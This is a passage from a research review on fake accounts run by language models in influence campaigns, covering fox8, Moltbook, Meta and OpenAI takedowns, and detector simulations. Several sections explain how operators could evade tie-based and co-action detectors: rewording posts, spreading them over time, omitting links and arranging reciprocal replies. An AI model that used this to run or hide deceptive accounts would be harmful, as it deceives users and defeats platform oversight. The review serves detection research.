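Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 fake accounts in eight weeks, Twitter suspended 38 of 120 in 30 days, and Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts within two weeks. The platforms and dates differ, so these figures are weak evidence of whether detection has improved.

There is no sign that any of these accounts were detected because of their weak ties. Boshmaf and colleagues found that Facebook acted because users flagged the accounts as spam. Freitas and colleagues attribute Twitter's suspensions mainly to how they registered the accounts and to the poor quality of the generated text. Ho gives no reason for Reddit's decisions. The 13 remaining Zurich accounts stayed active for months, and according to the abstract, no user ever raised a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

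The Facebook experiment also suggests that ties between fakes can help them. In a pilot, Facebook blocked 14 of 15 accounts that had neither befriended one another nor posted updates. Boshmaf and colleagues think the later accounts looked more human because they did both. Ties between fakes may make the group easier for an algorithm to find, but a user who looks at one profile sees only what appears to be a person with friends.

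### From one reply to a lasting tie

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* offers some evidence on whether people keep a tie to a model-run account, though from an artificial network. Participants in the 2025 study chose whom to follow in each of three rounds, and one option was a bot run by a language model. Of the participants who could follow the bot, 70.2% did so at least once, and 54.4% of those did so in all three rounds, which is about 38% of the whole group. But following takes very little effort when choosing whom to follow is part of the task, and a follow is one-sided.

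The experiments show that fake accounts can get accepted requests, mutual friends and single returned actions from a minority of people large enough to be useful. It is still unknown how often the same person keeps replying, which matters most for a weighted score. In the small network used earlier, for example, an attack edge needed ten returned replies to reach its full weight.

For a rough calculation, suppose that 17% of people answer a model-run account once, which is about the rate at which the Zurich comments earned deltas, and that everyone who answers has the same chance of answering each further message.

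| Chance of answering again each time | People who answer ten times, out of 10,000 approached |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 |
| 80% | 228 |
| 90% | 659 |

At 50%, the operator gets almost no strong ties and the score works well. At 90%, a fake account that approaches a few hundred people could have as many strong ties as an ordinary user. A platform could estimate the real figure without deceiving anyone by counting repeated replies in its records of banned model-run accounts. The estimate might be too low, because the accounts that make lasting friends are probably the hardest to catch.

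## Ties among accounts run by language models on real platforms

The most detailed public data on ties inside a covert network of model-run accounts dates from 2023, when the models probably only wrote the tweets. Operators have since given models more to do, but the companies and journalists who exposed the later campaigns have published follower totals at most. Researchers know far more about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the replies are public and the agents don't pretend to be people.

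### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency and apparently used ChatGPT to write their tweets. ChatGPT refused some requests with a stock phrase about being an AI language model, and the bots exposed themselves by carelessly posting these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They checked 100 by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites.

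Shared links are a co-action tie, so the part of the search that used them worked like the detectors of shared behaviour that researchers had tried on older campaigns. Yang and Menczer looked at interaction ties only after that, when they mapped who followed, reposted and replied to whom within the group.

On average, a fox8 account followed 13.4 others in the group and had 13.7 followers there. The averages are close because each follow within the group adds one to both totals. They therefore can't be used to measure reciprocity, which Yang and Menczer don't report. Yang and Menczer were more interested in how little the counts varied. The standard deviation of follower counts was only 5.2, whereas genuine accounts differ enormously in how many followers they have. If software had picked accounts to follow at random from within the group, the standard deviation would have been about 3.7,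 so the follows were probably assigned almost at random.

Most of the fox8 accounts' ties led out of the group, although Yang and Menczer call the follow network very dense. The average account had 74 followers, about 60 of them outsiders, and followed 140 accounts, about 127 of them outside the group. Many of the outsiders may have been bots too. Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, so some of the followers could date from before the accounts joined the botnet. But if even half of those 60 followers were genuine, a method that looks for a block of fakes connected to genuine accounts by only a few attack edges could easily have missed fox8.

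Replies made up 36% of the fox8 bots' tweets, so a tie strength score would have had many interactions to count. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% in Yang and Menczer's comparison group. That group was the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the telltale phrase, most of them probably run by people interested in AI.

The average fox8 bot had replied to roughly twice as many members of its own group as the average comparison account had. A fox8 account had 1,139 possible partners, and 0.2% of them is about 2.3. A comparison account had 7,971, and 0.016% of them is about 1.3. The percentages differ about twelvefold, but the chance for a single pair depends heavily on the size of the group. The twofold difference is still suspicious for accounts posing as strangers, though much less striking.

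Each fox8 bot had written around 50 replies but had replied to only two or three other bots. Most of the replies probably went to accounts outside the botnet, such as the cryptocurrency accounts it promoted. Many of the accounts that replied to, reposted or liked posts from the official account of one of the three websites were fox8 bots. Replies between the botnet and the comparison group were extremely rare, as the theory that bots have weak ties to genuine users would predict. However, the bots had no particular reason to approach the people in that group, so this is weak evidence about how their actual targets responded.

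Software for recognising model-written text failed to tell the bots from human accounts. Yang and Menczer argue that patterns of coordination can expose such accounts instead, and the ties within fox8 look engineered when one already knows which accounts belong to it. Yang and Menczer did not test whether those ties could have been used to find the group among other Twitter accounts.

### Replies on Moltbook

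Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with agents posting in topic communities, commenting, replying to comments and voting while people mostly watch. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the platform's first three and a half days, when 6,159 active agents wrote 115,031 comments. Almost every post received a comment, and the first typically arrived within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments got no reply.

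Holtz measures reciprocity as the share of links that also run the other way: if A has replied to B, has B ever replied to A? This is cruder than dividing the smaller reply count by the larger, because a single answer is enough. The reply network had 70,145 one-way links between 63,246 pairs of agents, which means that in 6,899 pairs both sides had replied. Each of those pairs contains two links, so

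reciprocity = 2 × 6,899 / 70,145 = 0.197

The links also carried few comments, at most 1.6 each on average. Few pairs can have come close to the ten returned replies that gave a tie full weight in the trust propagation example.

Holtz cites reciprocity of 30–70% in human online social networks. That range probably describes follows or friendships, which take less effort to return than a comment, so the comparison is rough. The short observation period also lowers the Moltbook figure, since half of all comments date from 30 January, the day before Holtz collected the data. However, agents that answer a post in 24 seconds should not need a week to answer a comment. The agents also did not reply at random. Random replies would have led to only about one link in 500 being reciprocated, although uneven activity accounts for some of the difference.

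Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, used data from 2 February, when the network had 17,417 accounts and 161,320 links. They compared the network with a null model that rewires links at random but keeps each account's number of incoming and outgoing links. They report suppressed reciprocity and high clustering, meaning that an agent's contacts were often linked to each other.

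Granovetter expected people with strong ties to share contacts, and phone call data show that they do. Agents on Moltbook seem to have shared contacts without interacting much, probably because a few agents were very popular. If hundreds of agents comment on posts by the same few popular agents, and those popular agents occasionally comment on each other's posts, they all end up with contacts in common. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites earlier work in which the top 10% of Moltbook posts collected 96.64% of all upvotes, and in Holtz's data the median agent had replied to only one other. Shared contacts among agents may therefore only mean that they read the same popular posts.

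The clustering result depends on the averaging method. For each agent, Holtz calculated what share of the possible pairs among its contacts had a link, and the mean was 0.470. Pooling all those pairs across the network gives 0.043, because the busiest agents have huge numbers of contacts, and most pairs of those contacts never interact. Hou and Ji call their measure an average but give the formula for the pooled version, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

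Hou and Ji's evidence on reciprocity is also less direct than their wording suggests, because it rests on how often particular patterns of links occur among three accounts. Patterns with mutual links were rarer than in the null model, but so was nearly every other connected pattern, including those with only one-way links. The agents may interact with fewer combinations of partners in general, rather than specifically failing to reciprocate.

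### The comparison with early Reddit

A later study, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026), provides a better human comparison. It compares 17.7 million Moltbook comments, collected up to 31 July 2026, with 3.1 million Reddit comments from January to July 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. Reddit was then similar to Moltbook in design and stage of development.

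Di Ciocco and colleagues also counted patterns among three accounts. The pattern in which one account comments on two others, who neither reply nor interact with each other, was considerably more common on Moltbook than on Reddit. Most other patterns were more common on Reddit, including those in which two users comment on each other. Moltbook's one-sidedness therefore lasted beyond its chaotic first days. They report the relative frequency of each pattern rather than a reciprocity rate, so we can't tell whether reciprocity had risen from 0.197 by July.

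Most agents didn't stay long. Tens of thousands of accounts had a lifetime of under two weeks, while only hundreds lasted three months or more. The lifetimes of Reddit users were spread much more evenly, and those who had been there longest were especially active. Friendships can't build up years of history on a site where most accounts are gone within two weeks, whatever the models running them can do.

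Two other differences could lower reciprocity among agents. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compares matched communities on the two sites during Moltbook's first two weeks. It reports that over a third of agents posted in several communities, against fewer than 1% of Reddit users, and that a few hyperactive accounts produced most of the agents' content. An agent that spreads its comments across communities has fewer chances to meet the same partner again. Agents also rarely escalate a conflict and usually disengage, according to *MoltNet* (2026), which follows 148,000 agents over a month. People who quarrel online reply to each other at length, which looks like a strong, mutual tie when tie strength is measured by counting replies. Hostile exchanges may therefore account for some of the higher reciprocity among humans.

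### Why Moltbook is weak evidence about covert campaigns

Moltbook agents register openly as AI agents and mostly have no common goal. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes them as personal assistants, coding agents and other tools that take part in the site alongside their main jobs. Thousands of different owners set them up, and probably few of those owners had any reason to make their agent keep up a relationship with a particular account for months.

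A campaign operator can tell fifty agents to answer one another every day, or to avoid one another completely, and a model will probably follow either instruction. Hou and Ji warn that human-written prompts and goals may explain some of the patterns they found. Low reciprocity on Moltbook is evidence of what agents do when nobody has asked them to build relationships, so it can't be used to predict the ties of agents with a common purpose, such as the simulated campaigners that Orlando and colleagues told to promote a candidate.

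Moltbook also can't show whether fake accounts lack strong ties to genuine users, because it has hardly any genuine human users. Its data therefore contain almost none of the ties between fake and genuine accounts, which a detector would treat as attack edges.

Some accounts on the site may well have been coordinated. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. One template advertised a cryptocurrency and appeared 2,050 times. He could not generally tell whether repeated text came from organised spam or from models stuck in a loop. He also had no list of which accounts shared an owner, which researchers would need to compare ties inside a campaign with ties outside it.

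The site could still help calibrate detectors. A detector fitted to human friendships would treat shared contacts as a sign of closeness, and it would be wrong much of the time on a platform with many openly labelled agents.

### What model companies and investigators have published

In May 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on covert uses of its models. Michigan Public (2024) reported that operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used them to write comments in several languages and invent names and biographies for fake accounts. A year later, GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) described an operation that had generated what looked like marketing material for its own fake social media campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI shut down two more operations, from Russia and Iran, that used fake journalists and a supposed think tank,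 according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

A company that provides a language model has direct records of what operators asked the model for, but it has to look at the platforms, as any outsider would, to find out who replied to the resulting posts. Its reports are therefore a good source on how operators produce text but a poor one on ties between accounts.

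Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, found at least 400 X accounts that promoted figures and policies of the second Trump administration. According to its summary, *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns*, the operators used a language model to write many slightly different versions of the same message. Campaigns used to paste identical text across accounts, which is easy to search for. Varying the wording weakens the co-action tie based on identical text, but it doesn't hide who replied to whom or which posts the accounts reposted. Alethea doesn't say in the summary whether it examined replies or reposts.

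### Accounts that comment on their own side's posts

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August 2026, describes several campaigns whose accounts interacted with one another. The largest involved 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts run from Israel. Meta removed them and considers the network an influence-for-hire operation with several clients. The operators set up accounts and pages that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts then used AI to write relevant comments in bulk on the posts from those accounts and pages, so that the posts would reach more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

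The network's tie strength scores would depend on whether the mothers reply to the children's comments. If they never do, every tie between a mother and a child has a reciprocity of 0, however often the child comments. Children that comment on the same post also gain co-action ties with each other, so a detector of shared behaviour would have far more evidence than one that looks for close pairs. Operators could easily have the mothers reply, which would raise each pair's tie strength score and make the network easier to find by its internal ties.

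Two Iranian networks also boosted their own posts. One targeted several African countries and used fake accounts to comment on its posts and make them seem popular, but its operators also posted in local activists' Facebook groups. The other targeted Azerbaijan, and its accounts commented on both the network's invented news outlets and real ones. Posting in real groups and commenting on real outlets gave genuine users a chance to reply, but Meta does not report how many did.

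A different Iranian network targeted the United States with 35 accounts that posed as students, activists and graphic designers. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram accounts, more than 2,000 for every account removed. If most of those followers were genuine, the network was far from an isolated block of fakes. But following a meme account is a one-sided tie. The operators also sought closer ties, tagging real journalists and politicians in their posts. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that they also sent private messages to prominent politicians and news outlets proposing collaborations, but none of the proposals led to anything. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that engagement had been "meaningful but limited".

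That outcome fits the idea that operators can collect one-sided ties much more easily than mutual ones. But it comes from only one campaign, and a senator's office is a far harder target than an ordinary user with time to chat.

Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes their makers were storing them for later use. An older account looks less suspicious than one created last week, but if it hasn't interacted with anyone, a tie strength score based on replies would rate it no higher than a new one.

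Meta maintains that detection based on behaviour still works against campaigns that use AI. It identified the networks through "behavioral signals, technical indicators, and network analysis", and argues that operators can't easily hide all of these. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, one set of accounts still posted in sync, publishing identical narratives in very short succession. But Meta doesn't explain what "network analysis" covers. It could mean looking at who replies to whom, or at which accounts share a device or an internet address. Meta's claim, like any takedown list, also covers only the campaigns that the platform caught.

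### Agents that open and run the accounts

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had downloaded Chinese open-source models and built agents from them, in most cases with the safeguards switched off (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. The report relied on US officials and security researchers. The officials, who were not authorised to speak publicly, called it one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

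*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, reports that investigators concluded that states were behind the Chinese and Iranian campaigns and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. People who knew the campaigns described them as crude. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that operators can run open models on their own hardware, where no company can shut them down. In that case, no model company has a record of the prompts either, so outside investigators have even less evidence beyond what the accounts do.

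One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US security official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts and comments about Israel's coming elections and argued both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that co-founder Maor Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and put agents in control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success.

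If Sellek is right that the company bought the accounts, its agents did not handle the first stage. He has an obvious interest in making the project sound small and harmless, but he confirmed on the record that agents controlled about a thousand accounts on real platforms, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing.

Investigators have published very little about the ties in any of these networks. The table also includes a Russian network that used AI-generated analysts and journalists to promote a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. Meta removed that network.

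| Network | Accounts | What exposed it | Published data on ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fox8 | 1,140 | Accidental refusals and links to three websites | Follows, replies and reposts within the group |
| Pro-Trump network found by Alethea | At least 400 | Not stated in Alethea's summary | None in the summary |
| Israeli "Mother-Child" network | 1,259 | Meta's investigation of suspected campaigns in the region | Follower totals |
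| Iranian network aimed at the US | 35 | An internal investigation at Meta | Follower totals |
| Russian network with the fake think tank | 15 | Information from OpenAI | Follower totals |
| IntelEye's accounts | About 1,000 working | Not disclosed | None |

Meta's investigators may have used tie strength to some extent, since Meta has all the necessary records. There is no sign that anyone used it to investigate the other networks.

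### Whether autonomous campaigns exist at scale

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. Daniel Schroeder, the lead author, had warned earlier in the year that human-like agents could evade detection, so he is unlikely to be playing down the danger. Meta said in August that it had broken up several networks experimenting with automated systems for making and distributing content, but had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale".

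Part of the disagreement with the US officials is about definitions. Schroeder and colleagues reserve "swarm" for a group of agents that have lasting roles or identities, coordinate, adapt, and divide the work among themselves. They exclude sets of invented people that an operator manages centrally, and campaigns in which a model only produces content. By that definition, fox8 isn't a swarm and, as far as anyone can tell, neither is the network that Alethea found. The officials described agents that opened accounts and coordinated messages, but they did not say that the agents changed their approach when people ignored them.

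Descriptions of the Iranian campaign differ on how much of it was automated. The New York Times reported that agents had created accounts that posed as Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and drew nearly 80,000 followers. The Iranian network that Meta described had 79,400 followers, and its accounts also posed as Americans and tagged people in the same way. Meta acted on it in about the same period, so it is almost certainly the same operation, or the part of it that ran on Instagram. Yet Meta wrote that human operators had used AI for some of the content, and did not mention agents. The officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked or chose not to publish. They may also have exaggerated by describing a campaign with a few automated steps as fully automated. Outsiders can't check either explanation without logs or a list of accounts.

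Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and models to come before autonomous swarms. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, while models would supply volume, translation and consistent personas. There are already signs of this division of labour. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects campaigns led by agents to become more common, because agents can both blend in and work at scale.

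On the public evidence, agents ran accounts in several campaigns in 2026, probably over a thousand accounts in IntelEye's case, and ran them rather badly. Nobody has shown that a large group of these agents learned from its failures. Platforms could look for such learning in their records of banned accounts. Agents that adapt should gradually stop approaching people who ignore them, and genuine users should answer a larger share of their comments each month. In a campaign that follows a fixed script, that share would stay about the same until the platform removed the accounts.

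## Simulated campaigns in which every member is known

Researchers who study real campaigns can never be sure they have found every account. In a simulation they create the accounts themselves, so they know which ones are fake, including those no detector would have caught. People can't reliably label accounts by hand. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test in which human annotators labelled social spam bots with less than 24% accuracy, and those bots came years before ChatGPT.

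Simulation also avoids deceiving real users. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) presents a closed platform built for this reason. Its agents react to live posts from Bluesky, a network similar to X, but interact only with each other.

The drawback of simulations is that their designers have to decide how genuine users behave. Tie strength depends on whether those users answer fake accounts, but in most simulations another language model plays them, or they come from an archive and can't answer. Simulations are therefore better evidence about ties inside a campaign than about attack edges, the ties between fake and genuine accounts.

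### Ten campaign agents and their teammates

Orlando and colleagues ran each version of their campaign three times, for 50 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, controlled all ten campaign agents and all forty ordinary users, half of whom opposed the campaign's politics. The researchers then combined the comments and reposts between campaign agents into one network.

| Within the campaign group | Common goal only | Teammates known | Regular strategy meetings |
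| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density (share of possible links that exist) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Clustering | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of comments that went to teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Each agent had nine teammates among the 49 other accounts, so an agent commenting at random would have sent them 18% of its comments. Agents that didn't know who their teammates were still sent them 48% of their comments. They presumably found each other by promoting the same candidate and hashtag, which suggests that an operator can't prevent ties inside a campaign just by not telling the agents who their teammates are.

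Knowing who the teammates were had about as much effect as holding meetings. Orlando and colleagues conclude that awareness alone can produce strong coordination. However, according to their appendix, the second prompt added explicit instructions to coordinate along with the names, so some of the increase may come from following those instructions. Reciprocity also had a standard deviation of 0.07 in every version, which is large compared with a rise of 0.12, and Orlando and colleagues considered three runs too few for a useful significance test.

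It is hard to tell whether the coordinated agents' reciprocity of 0.68 is suspicious, because the paper gives no figure for the ordinary agents. If those agents also returned two thirds of their links, reciprocity would be useless for telling the groups apart. Moltbook's rate of 0.197 can't stand in for the missing figure, because it comes from thousands of agents with no common goal.

The group was also so small that nearly all the possible ties between its agents formed. An agent with nine possible partners can easily interact with all of them in 50 rounds. To reach the same density in a campaign of 1,000 accounts, each account would have to interact with nearly 900 others, whereas the average fox8 bot had replied to two or three. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that this saturation may hide differences between their better-organised versions.

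The reported density of 0.89 and reciprocity of 0.68 also can't both be the usual measures of the same directed network. Ten agents have 90 possible one-way links, so a density of 0.89 means that about 80 exist and 10 are missing. Each missing link can leave at most one other link unreturned, so at least 70 of the 80, or 88%, would have to be mutual. The paper has no formulas that would explain the discrepancy. Density may count pairs and ignore direction, in which case 40 of the 45 pairs had interacted.

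The evidence on co-action ties is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison with ordinary agents. The average similarity between agents' reposts was 0.11 for ordinary agents, 0.28 for campaign agents that shared only a goal, and 0.35 for campaign agents that held meetings. Campaign agents' posts were also much more alike in content, at about 0.9 compared with 0.6 for ordinary agents. Nobody ran a detector on these accounts, so there is no AUC for either kind of tie.

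With better organisation, the campaign's reposts from ordinary agents rose from 0.75 to 1.19 per post, while comments stayed at about 0.33. This fits the pattern on real platforms, where one-sided attention is easier to get than conversation. The campaign agents did try to get more comments, and some recommended in their meetings finding people discussing related topics and asking them questions. But random draws partly determined which actions agents took, so the steady comment rate may be an artefact of the simulator.

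### Agents whose ties grow and fade

Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, built a tie strength score into the simulation itself. Thirty agents run by GPT-4o mini discussed climate change for 15 rounds. They could post, comment, send private messages and vote on what others wrote. All started as strangers, with ties of 0.

Suppose agent A's tie to agent B has strength s. If A messages or mentions B, or comments or votes on something B wrote, the strength becomes

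s + min{Δ, (1 − s) × (e − ξ)}

Here e rates the interaction from 0 to 1, ξ is the value e must exceed for the tie to grow, and Δ is the largest possible increase in one round. The factor 1 − s slows growth as the tie gets stronger. If A ignores B for a round, the strength falls to s × 2^(−1/h), where h is the half-life in rounds.

For example, with a tie of 0.4, a rating of 0.7, a threshold of 0.2 and a maximum increase of 0.2, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This exceeds the maximum, so the tie grows by 0.2 to 0.6. If A then ignores B for one half-life, the tie drops to 0.3.

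The rating combines whether A tells B anything new, whether their feedback is mutual, how much approval they express and how warm their private messages are. Schneider and colleagues also had a language model rate the text of each interaction. Networks built from the model's ratings more often resembled real ones in density, clustering and the number of steps between agents. With the four-part rating, the results depended more on how strong a tie had to be to count.

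The simulation has no campaign, no fake accounts and no detector, so it doesn't test whether the score can tell fake accounts from genuine ones. An operator could also easily fool a platform that used this score, because novelty and warmth depend on what the agents write, and a language model can produce both.

The experiment offers a small test of whether agents can win attention on purpose. Schneider and colleagues rewarded agents for behaviours such as exploring new topics, exchanging messages and getting others to mention them. Agents generally learned to explore new topics most easily and had more difficulty with goals that depended on other agents. Some goals were impossible to reach in principle because an agent would have had to control the others. The theory of attack edges relies on the same limit, which appeared here even though most of the other agents were friendly, and real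 strangers often aren't.

### Bots that nobody can answer

Qiao and colleagues archived a year of activity by 1,907 human accounts in six Reddit news communities, ending in June 2024, and added 1,000 simulated bots run by GPT-4o mini to this archive. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and to hide it among discussions of other news. The model chose which posts and comments each bot answered.

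The researchers then tried 11 detectors. One that used only the text was right 50.8% of the time, worse than calling every account human, which would have been right 66% of the time. Detectors that used account statistics, such as how often an account posted, were right 71% to 78% of the time. The best detector, BotRGCN, also used the network of replies and reached 89.9%.

That result is weaker support for detecting bots by their ties than it appears, because the humans came from an archive and couldn't respond. Every link between a bot and a human therefore ran from the bot to the human, and the bots' reciprocity with people was exactly 0 by construction. Qiao and colleagues recognise that this gap helped the graph-based detectors. A rule that flagged every account no human had ever answered would have caught all 1,000 bots, but its success would have been no evidence of how it would perform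 on real users.

To test their explanation, they reversed the direction of some links at random. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they reversed more. Reversing a link makes it look as if the human commented on the bot, but it doesn't add a reply, so if there was only one comment between the two, their reciprocity is still 0. The experiment therefore shows that the detectors were sensitive to the direction of links, but not how well they would work when people reply to the bots.

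Qiao and colleagues also found that links from humans to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of all links in samples from three older datasets. They expect this share to rise as bots become more human-like, and graph-based detectors to perform worse as a result.

Later results on the same data vary widely. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of BotRGCN, which were between 57% and 69% accurate, and another graph-based detector, which reached 97%. The paper's own detector reached 99% with profile information alone, but that may reflect how the simulator filled in profiles more than how a real operator would. The order in which an account posted and replied gave only 55%, but it doesn't include whom the account replied to, so this result doesn't test ties.

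Wang and colleagues also list 1,000 genuine users and 1,906 bots, almost exactly the reverse of the original counts. They may have swapped the labels. A swap would change a detector's precision but not its accuracy.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, found that graph-based detectors did markedly worse against bots with human-like tie patterns.

### Campaigns hidden in real Telegram messages

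Researchers can avoid simulating ordinary users by adding an invented campaign to real messages. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) did this with a campaign written by GPT. The method estimates whether each message is AI-generated, then looks for concentrations by user, time and topic. It recovered clear campaign patterns from the text without using ties between accounts.

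In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested links between accounts. They collected 1.07 million messages from March to August 2025 from 195 public channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. The channels were on Telegram, a messaging service where a channel broadcasts to its subscribers.

They then added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data, without posting anything to Telegram. Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news. It also published either one or four posts a day pushing a fictional story, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. An open model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the text. There were 20 kinds of campaign, with three versions of each.

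The five detectors looked for pairs of channels that

- posted identical text within an hour,
- posted the same web address within an hour,
- posted in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict,
- used similar wording within six hours, or
- posted messages with a similar meaning within six hours, even if one was in English and the other in Russian.

To correct for chance matches between busy channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis divide the number of matches by the channels' activity:

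w_ij = c_ij / √(n_i n_j)

Here c_ij is the number of matching pairs of messages from channels i and j, and n_i and n_j are the numbers of original posts. Suppose two campaign channels each publish 196 posts in two weeks and have 56 matches. Their tie has a weight of 56/196, or 0.29. Two news channels with 5,000 posts each and 200 matches have a tie with a weight of 0.04. In early tests that did not divide by post counts, large ordinary channels scored as more suspicious than the campaign channels. A channel's final score is the sum of the weights of its five strongest ties.

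The table gives the AUCs for some of the campaigns. Each campaign had ten channels and published four campaign posts per channel per day unless its row lists different numbers. "Together" means within five minutes, and "spread out" means over six hours.

| Campaign | Identical text | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
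| Copied text, spread out | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, five channels | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Vague story, paraphrased, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague story in each channel's own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

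Detection by shared web addresses was perfect when the campaign posted a link and no better than guessing when it didn't. An operator with a language model can therefore defeat three of the five detectors with almost no effort, by rewording the posts, spreading them out and leaving out the link. The AUCs for detection by identical text fall below 0.5 after paraphrasing, probably because real channels sometimes copy each other and the campaign's channels hardly ever do.

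Posts with similar meaning are much harder for a campaign to avoid, because it has to keep making the same point. The detector based on similar meaning had an AUC of 1.00 against every campaign with four posts a day, including those that mixed languages and those that ran during the war between Israel and Iran.

All five detectors use co-action ties. The data also records who forwarded whom, but the detectors did not use this information, so their AUCs are not evidence for or against a tie strength score.

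### Why quiet campaigns are hard to pick out

The AUCs for similar meaning were still high against the two quiet campaigns in the table, at 0.94 and 0.87, but only 10% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the first campaign, and 3% to the second. An analyst who checked those ten would find at most one campaign channel.

The AUC can be high while the precision is low because real channels greatly outnumber the campaign's. With an AUC of 0.94, an average of 6% of the real channels still rank above a campaign channel. That is about 12 of the 195, enough to fill the top ten. With an AUC of 0.87, about 25 real channels rank above it.

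Lowering the threshold catches more of the campaign but also more real channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the threshold so that the detector found 80% of the campaign's channels. For the loud campaigns, it then wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the quieter campaign written in each channel's own voice, it wrongly flagged 16.6%, or about four real channels for every campaign channel it caught.

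The detector made these mistakes at different rates across political groups. It flagged 30% of what the study calls alternative-geopolitics channels, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones.

The detector based on wording made different mistakes. During the war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 56% of the intelligence collectors, compared with 8% of Palestinian and Arab channels. Eight channels is a small sample, but the change from none to five shows that the unfairness depends on the detector and the campaign as well as on the group.

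Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that channels which relay the same news agencies, or repeat each other's points, look most like a campaign.

### When language models also play the ordinary users

The same researchers then built a simulated version of the Telegram network. A language model played 100 channels, using each real channel's description, sample posts and usual level of activity. Another 20 channels, run by governments and state media, replayed their real messages.

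None of the detectors worked in the simulation. The meaning detector had perfectly detected this kind of paraphrased campaign in the real data, but here its AUC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. The wording detector did about as well, and the other three were no better than guessing. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, the meaning detector also flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 other channels.

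This is partly because the campaign channels hid their message better. They published an average of 45.5 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, so their four daily campaign posts fell from 29% of their output to 8%.

The larger problem was that the simulated channels were too similar even before any campaign was added. The typical channel had a similarity score of 6.1, about 40 times the score of 0.14 for the same channels in real life. A score of 6.1 from five ties means an average weight of 1.2 per tie, or more than one match for every post. All the agents read the same news and wrote about it in the style of the same model, so they already looked like one large campaign.

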